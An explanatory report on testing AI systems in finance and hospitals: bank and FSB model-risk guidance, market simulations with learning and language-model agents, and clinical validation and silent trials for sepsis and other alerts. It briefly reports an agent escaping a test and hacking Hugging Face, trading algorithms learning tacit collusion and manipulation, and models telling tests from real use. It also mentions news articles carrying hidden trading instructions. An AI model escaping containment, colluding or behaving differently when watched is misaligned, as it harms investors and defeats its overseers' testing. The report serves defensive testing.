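For 15 years, US banks tested their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the two other federal bank regulators, replaced it on 17 April. The new guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable in itself, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

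The guidance covers other AI models but not generative or agentic AI, which a footnote describes as new and fast-changing. The footnote leaves banks to choose suitable controls for these through their own risk management. The guidance also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so it probably wouldn't cover a router like Knight's. The regulators have promised a request for information on AI models, according to the consultancy Protiviti, but that is an early step towards new guidance.

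For the models it covers, the guidance recommends testing on data and periods that developers did not use to build them. Validation, a critical check of whether a model performs as expected, should normally come before first use. If a bank cannot wait, it should restrict the model or watch it more closely. The guidance also recommends that banks consider the combined risk of models that share data, assumptions or methods, which is a step towards testing for monoculture, but only within one bank.

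The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, does address agents. It published the final version of 12 non-binding practices for adopting AI on 15 October 2026. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a presentation on the June draft, describes them as a reference, mainly for boards and senior managers, and says they are not intended to set an international standard.

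Four of the Financial Stability Board's twelve AI practices concern governance across the whole firm. The other eight cover an AI system's life cycle, and Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) says their subjects include risk assessment, model selection, data, explainability, performance and human oversight. The final version recommends that firms test systems before use and monitor them afterwards, with more effort for more important and riskier uses, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). Test data should be accurate, complete and reliable. If a firm cannot explain how a system reaches its outputs, it should consider a more explainable one or add other controls.

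The FSB strengthened its draft advice on agents in the final version. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval. A firm can test such a trigger in a replay. If the invented agent needs approval for any sale above £5 million (an illustrative figure), the test should check whether the agent can avoid the trigger by splitting the sale into six smaller ones, and what it does if nobody answers for ten minutes.

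In the UK, the FCA said in October 2026 that firms must stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure, as Legal 500 reports.

### What is harder with language-model agents

A conventional trading program usually produces the same orders each time a firm replays the same data, so one successful replay is good evidence that the program handles that case correctly. A language model may give different answers to the same input, because most services choose partly at random among likely words. The answers can still vary when this randomness is turned off. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. The answers varied mainly because the results of the model's arithmetic changed slightly with the number of requests the computer was processing together. The researchers removed the variation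 by changing the software that ran the model, but a firm that rents a model from a provider usually cannot do this.

The firm therefore has to estimate how often an agent makes a serious mistake. If the true rate is one in 1,000 runs, a test of 1,000 independent runs has a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of finding no serious mistakes. The firm needs about 3,000 runs without a serious mistake to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. An agent that makes 200 decisions a day makes 1,000 in a five-day trading week, so a rate just under one in 1,000 would still mean about one serious mistake a week. The estimate also holds only for situations like those in the test.

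Past data can also mislead because the model's training data may have covered the same events. An agent that sells shares before the crash of March 2020 may be drawing on accounts of the crash itself. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that language models could recall exact past values of economic and market data, and that instructing a model to ignore later information did not reliably work. A fair test has to use data from after the model's training ended, which often means only months of data that may not include a crisis.

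A provider can also change a model after the firm has tested it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart in 2023 and found that accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The comparison shows how much behaviour can change under one product name, though the models are old and the task has little to do with trading. The EU regulation requires a firm to review material changes before they reach its live systems, which it can't do if the provider doesn't announce them.

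Where the provider allows it, a firm can fix the exact version in its contract and treat each replacement as a new release. It can also run the same test cases every morning and stop the agent if the results fall outside their normal range. Many firms may be relying on suppliers' promises instead. According to Legal 500, 81% in the Bank of England and FCA survey relied on supplier assurances and contractual arrangements for their most important third-party systems. If one provider supplies all 50 funds in the invented example, an update can change all their agents on the same day, after each fund has tested the old version.

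An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and tools, such as a news search or a link to a broker. The final FSB report, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), warns that new tools or prompts can change agents' actions and capabilities. A firm should therefore record the model version, instructions, tools and permissions together, and retest when any of them changes. It cannot test every setup, since ten optional tools alone allow 1,024 combinations. The model also reads news articles, so a replay should include false reports and articles with hidden instructions to trade.

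The test environment should also keep the agent from reaching outside systems. CNA cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A trading agent under test should have no passwords for live accounts and no network connection to a real broker. Once the agent goes live, separate conventional software should enforce its order limits, because a firm can test that software with ordinary replays and the limits will hold whatever the model produces.

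## Simulating markets with many AI agents

Researchers can't make 50 similar funds sell together in a real market, so they build artificial markets, fill them with AI agents and record how the agents affect one another. These experiments are good at showing how a harmful feedback loop could start, but much worse at estimating how far prices would fall.

### How a simulated market works

Each agent starts with some cash, some shares and a way of choosing its orders. An agent may follow a fixed rule, learn by trial and error, or be a language model that reads a description of the situation (the prompt) and replies with an order. The designer also decides what each agent knows. This choice alone can produce herding, because agents that all receive the same news are more likely to act alike.

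A pricing rule turns the orders into prices. The rule can be an order book, which matches buyers with waiting sellers as a stock exchange does, or a call auction, which collects everyone's orders and sets the single price at which purchases equal sales. Some simulators use only a formula that lowers the price by a set amount for each £1 million sold. The formula needs little computing power, but it assumes there is always a buyer, so it can't reproduce the minutes in May 2010 when buyers almost disappeared.

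The designer then applies a shock, such as a 2% price fall or a false news report, and records what follows. Useful measures include the largest price fall, the correlation between agents' orders and the amplification factor.

The experiment also needs a comparison group of agents that follow fixed rules. Suppose, for illustration, that a 2% shock becomes a 7% fall in a market of 50 language-model agents. If the same shock becomes a 6.5% fall in a market of 50 simple programs with the same risk limit, the language models account for only half a percentage point of the fall.

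### A run on a fund

In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated a run on an investment fund with 50 investors, who hold one share each. Twenty of them always keep their shares. The other 30 are AI agents, and each chooses once whether to redeem its share now for a payment of 1 or keep it until the fund's investments pay off.

Redemptions hurt those who stay, because the fund has to sell 1.25 of assets to pay out 1. The payoff from staying also depends on the strength of the economy, or "fundamentals", which the model represents by a number θ between 0 and 1. If W other investors redeem, staying pays

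2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

The table gives the results for three values of θ. Redeeming always pays 1.

| Fundamentals (θ) | Staying pays, if nobody else redeems | If 20 others redeem | If all 29 others redeem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 (weak) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 0.60 (intermediate) | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.80 (strong) | 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.05 |

Whatever the others do, an investor does better to redeem when fundamentals are weak and to stay when they are strong. When fundamentals are between about 0.5 and 0.77, the better choice depends on what the others do. As in a bank run, everyone gains if all 30 stay, but an investor who expects the rest to redeem should redeem too.

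The researchers tried two kinds of agent. One used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. It keeps a score for each action, usually takes the action with the higher score, and uses the payoff to update the score of the action it took. The researchers trained these agents for 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times. The other was a language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528. The researchers sent it the same prompt separately for each of the 30 investors, with its randomness setting at zero, and ran the experiment three times.

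Both kinds of agent made the right choice when fundamentals were clearly weak or strong. In between, the Q-learning agents all switched from redeeming to staying at the same level of fundamentals, about 0.56, while the language-model agents split between redeeming and staying.

The researchers then added a risk of default by having the fund's investments return 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff unchanged. The language-model agents behaved almost exactly as before, but the Q-learning agents now redeemed together even at strong fundamentals, up to about 0.85. At 0.80, redeeming lowered their own average return, since staying pays more on average even if everyone else leaves.

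#### The hot stove effect

Anand and colleagues explain this with Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. After each round, a Q-learning agent in their experiment updated the score of the action it took:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest payoff

If θ is 0.80 and everyone stays, staying pays 2 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.6. Five defaults in a row would reduce an agent's score for staying from 1.6 to 1.6 × 0.9⁵ = 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance that any given five rounds all end in default is 1 in 3,125, but training is long enough for such runs to occur.

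After that the agent redeems, so it no longer observes the payoff from staying, and its low score for staying goes uncorrected. It still sometimes picks an action at random, but it does so less often as training goes on, and in less than 1% of rounds by the end. Each agent that leaves also reduces the payoff for those who stay, which lowers their scores for staying too.

The mass redemption therefore depends partly on how the researchers trained the agents. Agents that gave less weight to the latest payoff took longer to start redeeming. When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average payoff unchanged, the agents stopped redeeming at strong fundamentals. Constant experimentation would also have kept the scores more accurate, though Anand and colleagues consider it unrealistic because experimenting costs money. A firm that trains its agent in a simulator can experiment cheaply,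 so it has less excuse for deploying one that gives too much weight to a few rare losses.

#### Why identical language models disagreed

In their written reasoning, the language-model agents correctly calculated that at θ = 0.60, staying and redeeming pay the same if 20 others redeem. They differed over how many others would redeem. Some stayed because they assumed that everyone would choose the outcome that was best for all. Others redeemed because they assumed that the rest would play safe, treated each choice as equally likely, or prepared for the worst.

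All 30 agents used the same model and the same prompt. Tiny numerical differences between requests were enough to make them reason differently, because nothing in the prompt favoured one assumption over another. So agents that share a model will not necessarily make the same trades when the decision is close.

The agents no longer disagreed over assumptions when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ instead of the true value. All 30 then reasoned that each agent would redeem if its own estimate fell below a cutoff. With θ at 0.55 and errors of up to 0.05, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, depending on the estimate each had received. The Q-learning agents also stopped redeeming all at once when their estimates were this noisy, but they still redeemed more than theory predicts.

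Private estimates make the language-model agents more predictable but do not necessarily make the fund safer. With these numbers, agents should in theory redeem when their estimate of θ is below about 0.57. If θ is 0.52 and the estimates are accurate, everyone redeems, although each would have received 1.04 if all had stayed.

It is also unclear whether private estimates would have the same effect outside the experiment. The prompt described exactly how the errors arose, and in their reasoning, some agents named the economic theory that solves this problem. Anand and colleagues argue that the earlier disagreement shows the model was not reciting a known solution. That argument is persuasive for the first experiment but less so for this one, where the agents converged on the textbook answer.

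### Algorithms that learn to collude

Trading algorithms can also cause harm by coordinating with each other. As an illustration, suppose two funds know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $112, and that every million shares they buy raises the price they both pay by $1. If each buys 4 million shares, the price rises to $108 and each gains $16 million. If each buys only 3 million, the price rises to $106 and each gains $18 million.

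The second outcome is better for both funds but hard to sustain. A fund that secretly bought 4.5 million while the other bought 3 million would make $20.25 million, $2.25 million more than if it had also bought 3 million. However, if they trade repeatedly and the cheated fund responds by returning to 4 million, both earn $2 million less in every later round, which wipes out the cheating fund's extra profit within two rounds.

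Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that Q-learning algorithms can discover this strategy on their own. The algorithms traded as informed speculators in a simulated market with a dealer who set prices, long-term investors, and "noise traders" who bought and sold for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate, yet they earned more than they would have by competing.

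How they did so depended on the amount of noise. With little noise, a price of $107.50 in the example above would expose the cheat. The algorithms learned to hold back, because unusual prices set off aggressive trading by the others. With a lot of noise, they could no longer detect who had moved the price, but they still traded cautiously because they had stopped trading aggressively after some of those trades went badly by chance. At intermediate noise, neither mechanism worked well, and profits were close to the competitive level.

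*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The second closely resembles the hot stove effect, except that the bias raises the agents' profits here, whereas it cost them money in the fund run. Both mechanisms hurt other investors, because prices reflect less of what the speculators know and trading becomes more expensive.

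Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means having a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper itself denies any agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about the word. The choice of word does not change the effect on prices, but it might change the legal consequences. Goldstein notes that regulators have traditionally required evidence of communication or intent, which these algorithms would never produce, and suggests that this approach may have to change.

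No one has evidence yet on how often this happens in real markets, because public data do not show which traders use which algorithms. The simulated speculators also faced the same few rivals repeatedly, which makes retaliation easier to learn. A firm can check its own algorithm by running several copies together, forcing one to trade aggressively for a single round, and seeing whether the others retaliate.

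#### Planners that exploit trend-followers

The algorithms in that experiment reacted to past results. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the algorithms can plan by estimating how a trade now would change the market they face later. Their market also includes trend-followers, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

After good news, the planning algorithms bought enough to push the price above the share's true worth. The trend-followers then bought too, and the planners gradually sold to them before the price came back down. The planners coordinated this without communicating. They could do the same in reverse after bad news.

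The algorithms sustained such a scheme when there was enough trend-following in the market, and they made prices considerably more volatile. Economists would expect the scheme to collapse for two reasons. Once the price is far too high, each planner gains by selling before the others. If the price never rises far, the others have little means of punishing a planner that deviates. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*, published on 13 October 2026, brought the work to a wider audience.

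The invented portfolio agent sells whenever measured risk passes £2 million, so a rival that worked out the rule could profit by pushing volatility up, even though the agent isn't a trend-follower. A normal market simulation wouldn't test for this, but the fund manager could add a planning algorithm to the simulation and see whether the algorithm learns to trigger the limit.

### Language models as traders

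Experiments with language models in artificial stock markets have produced conflicting results. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built an open-source simulated market with an order book, dividends and partly filled orders. The models followed assigned roles such as value investor or market maker, and prices sometimes formed bubbles. He also found that prompts can make agents' behaviour correlated, and in Risk.net's *Academic warns of systemic risk from AI-powered trading* he warned of "very strange, correlated trading behaviour". Monoculture could therefore arise even among funds that use different models, if they copy their instructions from the same template.

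It is less clear whether language models produce bubbles without being told to. In experiments where people trade an asset whose value they can calculate, they often bid the price far above that value before it crashes. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) repeated this type of experiment with language models, both in markets where all agents used the same model and in markets where several models were mixed. Prices generally stayed near the asset's calculated value, and the agents finished with more similar portfolios than people do.

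*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its call auction, fourteen leading models showed many of the habits documented in human investors, and changing the prompts changed the size of the bubbles. The two experiments used different models and markets, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Until someone runs both sets of models in both markets, neither result is a safe basis for predicting how a new model will trade.

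In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) of the Federal Reserve repeated classic experiments on herding with language models as the participants. Each participant has some private information and can also see what others did. The models relied more on their own information than people do, which would make bubbles less likely, but changing the guidance in the prompt could induce them to herd.

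### What drives joint selling in wealth management

Kohli's simulation of AI agents that manage money for ordinary investors is closer to a real business than these experiments, because it includes automatic risk rules and clients as well as the model. The agents' opinions overlap to begin with. Kohli cites a finding that two leading models' measures of market sentiment had a correlation of 0.78. The risk rules then react to the same rise in volatility, and clients open their apps most often when prices are moving, which adds to the trading at the worst time.

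The risk rules caused the market-wide selling, so spreading clients across more AI providers would probably do little to prevent it. But spreading them out would limit the damage from false news fed to a single provider.

Replacing daily risk checks with monthly reviews looks more promising, but it exposes clients to more risk between reviews. Firms would also need to hold their reviews on different days, because otherwise they could still all sell at once.

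### Project Logos

The innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, owned by central banks) has begun to build its own market simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) places language-model agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules.

The partners want to see how the agents behave and how they differ from the rule-based managers. They also plan to study what makes the agents' decisions correlated, whether stress and uncertainty amplify the effects, and which interventions change the behaviour. They plan to produce a working prototype and a report that other central banks can build on.

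The BIS announced the project in June 2026, listing it as ongoing and giving no results. The design is promising because it includes the comparison group needed to separate the effect of language models from that of automated portfolio management in general. The project's value will also depend on how realistic the simulated market is. Central banks could help with this because they have access to confidential data on holdings that academic researchers usually lack.

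### How far the results carry

Every experiment described here simplifies the market, and some of the simplifications affect the results. In the fund run, each agent decides once and cannot see others leaving, so falling prices cannot trigger further sales. The fund also has to sell 1.25 of assets to raise 1. This 20% discount is plausible for assets that are hard to sell but very large for the shares of big companies in normal times. When Anand and colleagues varied this cost, the language-model agents made fewer unnecessary redemptions from funds whose assets were easier to sell, as theory predicts.

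Most of these numbers are assumptions chosen to make a mechanism visible. Researchers can instead calibrate a simulation by adjusting it until it reproduces measured features of real markets. This helps, but quite different simulations can match the same history and still give different predictions about the next crisis. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that its results are not forecasts of real financial crises, and neither are the others' results.

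Small changes in wording can also change how agents behave. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and investors from the prompt but kept the same payoffs, fewer agents redeemed. They suspect that financial language triggers caution the model learned in training. However, a prompt that described the fund in prose, without formulas, gave about the same results as the original. In a separate simulation by Vidler and a co-author, instructing the language model to be even slightly reluctant to trade stopped trading altogether.

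An agent may also behave differently in a test. Goldstein argues that experiments on AI agents are more credible than those on people, because the agents cannot distinguish a laboratory from a real market. This is reasonable for a Q-learning program, which has only a table of scores, but doubtful for language models. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could.

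A model may treat a prompt that lists payoffs and symbols as an exam question. A firm can reduce this problem by giving the simulated agent the same message formats, news feeds and tools it has in live use. The firm can then replay a recent week and compare the agent's simulated orders with the orders it placed live. If the simulated orders differ from the live ones by more than they differ between repeated runs of the replay, the simulation is probably a poor guide to the agent's live behaviour.

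### Running such a test

The hypothetical fund manager wants to know whether its agent would deepen a market fall if 49 similar funds had the same risk limit. It could take the steps below, and an authority could take the same steps with better data.

1. Write down the question and the pass marks before the first run, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.
2. Build the market with rule-based funds only, and try a case with a known answer. If the amplification factor is fixed at 0.6, a 2% shock must end as a 5% fall. Then check that large orders move prices by realistic amounts, and that the simulator can roughly reproduce a past crisis.
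3. Replace one of the 50 funds with the real agent, including its exact model version, instructions, tools and order limits. Then replace ten, and finally all 50.
4. Vary the other participants. Some runs should include patient buyers, funds with different models, or a planning algorithm that tries to exploit the agent.
5. Apply several shocks, such as a price fall, a false news report, a frozen price feed and an outage at the model's provider.
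6. Repeat every important case many times, then reword the prompts and repeat it again.
7. Switch on the safeguards, such as a cap on the pace of selling, and measure how much they help.

Repeating a simulation with language-model agents is expensive, because a single case with 50 agents, 100 rounds of trading and 60 runs needs 300,000 requests to the model. The manager can first test many cases with rule-based agents, which are cheaper to run, and then use language models only for the cases that look worst.

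Agents in the same market influence one another, so a run with 50 agents gives one observation of the market, not 50. Putting more agents in each run therefore doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. If three runs pass without a crash, the chance of a crash in any one run could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes 59 runs without a crash to be 95% confident that the chance is below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

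### What would count as a pass

No authority has set a standard for these tests. The marks below are illustrative, but a credible test needs something like each of them.

| Question | Illustrative pass mark |
| --- | --- |
| Does the simulator get a known case right? | A 2% shock with an amplification factor of 0.6 ends between 4.9% and 5.1% |
| Are the agents worse than fixed rules? | The average fall is at most 0.5 percentage points deeper than with rule-based funds |
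| How bad are the worst runs? | No fall greater than 10% in 59 runs |
| Does the result depend on wording? | The agents pass with each of five rewordings of the prompt |
| Do the safeguards work? | The pace cap holds in every run, and the kill switch leaves no open orders |

The second mark is not enough by itself. If the rule-based funds already turn a 2% shock into a 20% fall, agents that do no worse would meet it, but the market would still be dangerous. The third mark covers this case because its limit doesn't depend on the comparison group.

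A firm can conclude less from a pass than an authority can. The fund manager doesn't know what the other 49 funds hold, so a pass shows only that its agent is acceptable under the conditions it assumed. An authority can collect data on the holdings and limits of real funds. Anand and colleagues also want regulators to collect data on the types of AI that firms use, because their two kinds of agent failed in opposite ways. With those data, an authority could ask whether enough buyers would remain and whether trading pauses would be long enough.

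A failed simulation is often more useful than a pass because it gives the manager something to fix. If a simulation with 50 agents fails and one with ten passes, the manager learns that the danger depends on how many funds behave alike. The manager doesn't know that number for the real market, so it should test a range of correlations between funds' orders, then narrow the range with live data once the agent is trading. As with the agent's other tests, the manager should repeat at least the worst cases after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools.

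## Testing a clinical model before it affects patients

A fund that tests an agent with real orders can cap its loss in advance, but a hospital that tests an alert on real patients may injure them. The hospital should therefore do most of its testing before any nurse sees an alert. The usual order is to validate the model on the hospital's own past records, run a silent trial, rehearse the workflow with staff, release the alert on a few wards, and compare patients' outcomes with and without it. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* and *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* both recommend a silent phase before a model influences care. This order is based on reasoning about what each step can detect, not on comparisons between hospitals that do and don't follow it.

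### Validation on the hospital's own records

In a local validation, analysts run the model on a year or so of the hospital's past admissions, giving it only the data that were available at each moment, and compare its alerts with what happened to the patients. This detects a model that does not suit the hospital's patients or records. It takes some time from analysts and from the clinicians who check the recorded outcomes, and puts no patient at risk.

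The first version of Epic's sepsis model is the standard example of why testing before use matters. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, when hundreds of US hospitals already had it. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. The model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), but only 843 of those involved sepsis, giving it a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Of those 843 stays, only 183 involved patients whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, about one for every 38 stays the model flagged.

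Researchers often summarise such results with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63. Part of the gap comes from how each side defined a case of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient became septic. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its correct predictions may have reflected infections that doctors already suspected.

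*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65, so Michigan was not an outlier. Results differed greatly between hospitals.

These figures describe the original version of Epic's model. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. But Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025. They tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had adjusted it. The table shows the results when each system sets its alert threshold to catch 60% of cases. The share of visits flagged is calculated from the study's other figures.

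| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of visits flagged | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |

The second version did better at all four systems than the first, whose positive predictive value on the same visits was between 7% and 14%. But the threshold that caught 60% of cases at Emory would have caught fewer at Michigan, and Michigan's threshold would have flagged many more patients at Emory. A hospital that copies another's threshold therefore doesn't know how many cases it will miss.

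The 60% figure is also too high. The second version gives no reliable score in the first hour of a visit until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If the model catches 60% of the other 70%, it catches 42% of the total. The alerts were also already live, and an alert can prompt orders for antibiotics and cultures. The study's definition of sepsis required those orders, so alerts may have made some flagged patients count as septic. The researchers found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

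A hospital should almost always validate a model locally if it can test the model on its existing records. If the model needs data the hospital has never collected, such as readings from a new sensor, the first test has to be the silent trial. A small hospital with 30 cases a year may need to pool its records with those of similar hospitals.

### The silent trial

Past records are tidier than live data. For example, a laboratory record may show the time the blood was drawn, even though the result arrived an hour later. A silent trial exposes such problems because it runs a fixed version of the model on the same data feeds the model will use after release. It can also reveal that analysts chose the wrong patients for the earlier test. *DEPLOYR*, a paper on software for putting models into medical records, describes a test that excluded patients for reasons nobody could have known when the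 model had to make its prediction.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On past images, its AUC was 0.90. In a silent trial at a Toronto children's hospital in 2020, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it classified every kidney as needing surgery.

The new patients were younger, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The researchers then noticed that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to 0.85. After retraining, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial with new patients. No clinician had seen the faulty predictions, so they didn't affect anyone's treatment.

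#### Counting alerts the way nurses meet them

A silent trial also produces a realistic count of alerts, if analysts count them properly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* used data from the silent phase of the second version of Epic's sepsis model at three Massachusetts hospitals, and scored the same predictions in two ways. The usual method gives each patient one score, which is the highest from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and the highest from the whole stay for everyone else. This method gave an AUC of 0.86.

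The second method judged the model's output hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. This hourly measure is closer to what nurses experience, because they must decide about each alert as it arrives. Wong and colleagues got better hour-by-hour results with locally adjusted versions, but the positive predictive values of these versions over the next 12 hours were still only 3% to 5%.

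Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it fires. In the Massachusetts data, muting for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Early false alarms are common in patients who later become septic, and they muted alerts that would have been correct. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore test the model with muting on.

#### How large the trial must be

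The necessary size depends on how many patients deteriorate, because only they can show how many cases the alert misses. To estimate a sensitivity p to within d either way with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

deteriorations. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0025, or about 246. If 7% of patients deteriorate, the hospital needs about 3,500 admissions.

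The invented hospital has five serious deteriorations a day, so the trial would take about seven weeks. If the hospital accepted a margin of 10 points, 62 deteriorations would be enough, and the trial would take less than two weeks. But measuring sensitivity to within 5 points for a group that accounts for a tenth of deteriorations would take 16 months. A seven-week trial in summer also can't show how the model performs in winter, so the hospital might run the trial for longer than the formula requires.

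#### How hospitals do it in practice

These tests vary widely in size. The Massachusetts study covered 31,951 stays over eleven weeks, with 1,049 cases of sepsis. The first Toronto trial had 150 patients. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent deployment at a London children's hospital, with 1,052 admissions.

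There are no formal guidelines for silent trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which summarises an international review of such trials. Some trials in the review measured quantities of no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. The reviewers belong to a project that is writing guidance and wants silent trials to become mandatory, so they have a stake in finding current practice inadequate. However, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues also found little evidence when they searched for peer-reviewed studies of clinical AI after development for *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026). Only 18 studies qualified, and few of those followed a model in live use.

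#### What silence hides

*High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent deployment can suggest benefits to the workflow but can't establish that staff save time. The same is true of benefits to patients. Suppose, for illustration, that the invented alert flags four of the five patients who deteriorate each day, nurses had already noticed two of those four, and they respond in time to half of the remaining alerts. The alert then changes the care of one patient a day. A silent trial can measure how many of the deteriorating patients the alert flags, and can roughly estimate how many of those nurses had already noticed from the times of their notes and doctors' orders. It can't measure how often nurses would respond in time, because nobody received an alert.

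Silent trials need a live data connection, staff to maintain it and usually an ethics review. In the United States, reviewers may also have to decide whether the software is a medical device. A hospital can reasonably skip the silent trial for a low-risk tool that doesn't affect treatment, such as a forecast of how many beds cleaners will need to prepare. Silent trials are harder to run when a new model will replace a live one. The four health systems could not run both versions of Epic's model silently, because their staff depended on the alerts. A hospital in that position can keep the old model live and run the new one silently beside it, although the old model's alerts will affect some of the outcomes.

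### Rehearsing the workflow with staff

A hospital can estimate some of the work an alert creates without running the model. *Accelerating health system innovation*, an account of practice at Duke University's health system, describes a review, done before a model enters its silent phase, of the number of alerts per shift, the time each one takes and the consequences of a false alert.

A computer simulation can show how limited staff time affects a model's benefit to patients, which an accuracy test does not measure. In 2021, Kenneth Jung and colleagues at Stanford simulated the use of a model that identifies patients likely to die within a year, so that staff can discuss their wishes for care. The benefit fell substantially because staff had limited time and some patients went home before anyone reached them. Following up with patients after discharge recovered some of that benefit, and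 was probably a better use of money than adding staff on the wards.

But a simulation includes only the behaviour its designers thought of, so a hospital should also rehearse with real staff. The invented hospital could take the busiest evening from its silent trial, perhaps with eight alerts in two hours, and replay it for a night team on a mock ward. The organisers would include a false alert, a patient who deteriorates without triggering an alert, and the stalled laboratory feed from the STPA. Observers would record how long each patient waited, which other tasks nurses dropped, and whether anyone noticed that the feed had stopped. They might discover that two nurses each assumed the other had gone to the patient, or that the person carrying the pager was on a break.

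A rehearsal might take ten people three hours. It is good at finding confusion over who does what, but poor at predicting how staff will behave after three months, because participants know they are being watched and have not yet sat through hundreds of false alarms. A hospital can skip the rehearsal if the model's output doesn't change anyone's work during a shift, or if a new model replaces an old one and sends no more alerts than before, to the same people with the same instructions.

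### A limited release

In a limited release, staff on a few wards receive the alerts and act on them. This is the first step that shows how staff respond to real alerts and the first that can harm patients. Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals decide beforehand which safety thresholds matter, how to pause the tool, and how staff will work without it.

Suppose the invented hospital first tries the alert on two 25-bed wards for eight weeks. At the hospital's average rates, those wards would have about 140 alerts and 35 serious deteriorations. If nurses reach 60% of the flagged patients within half an hour, 140 alerts are enough to estimate that share to within about 8 percentage points, but 35 deteriorations are far too few to show whether the alert saves lives.

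A small release also won't show the full effect on shared staff, just as a small trading account won't show how larger trades would move prices. A response team that easily handles alerts from two wards may fall hours behind when all 16 are connected and it receives eight times as many. The hospital should add wards in stages and measure waits on every ward, including those without the alert, where patients may wait longer because the team is busy elsewhere.

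The direct cost is modest and mainly covers training and someone to review alerts every day. Hospitals rarely have a good reason to skip this step. Even when a large trial supports a model, nurses at the next hospital may see its output on a different screen or at a different hour.

### Comparing patients' outcomes

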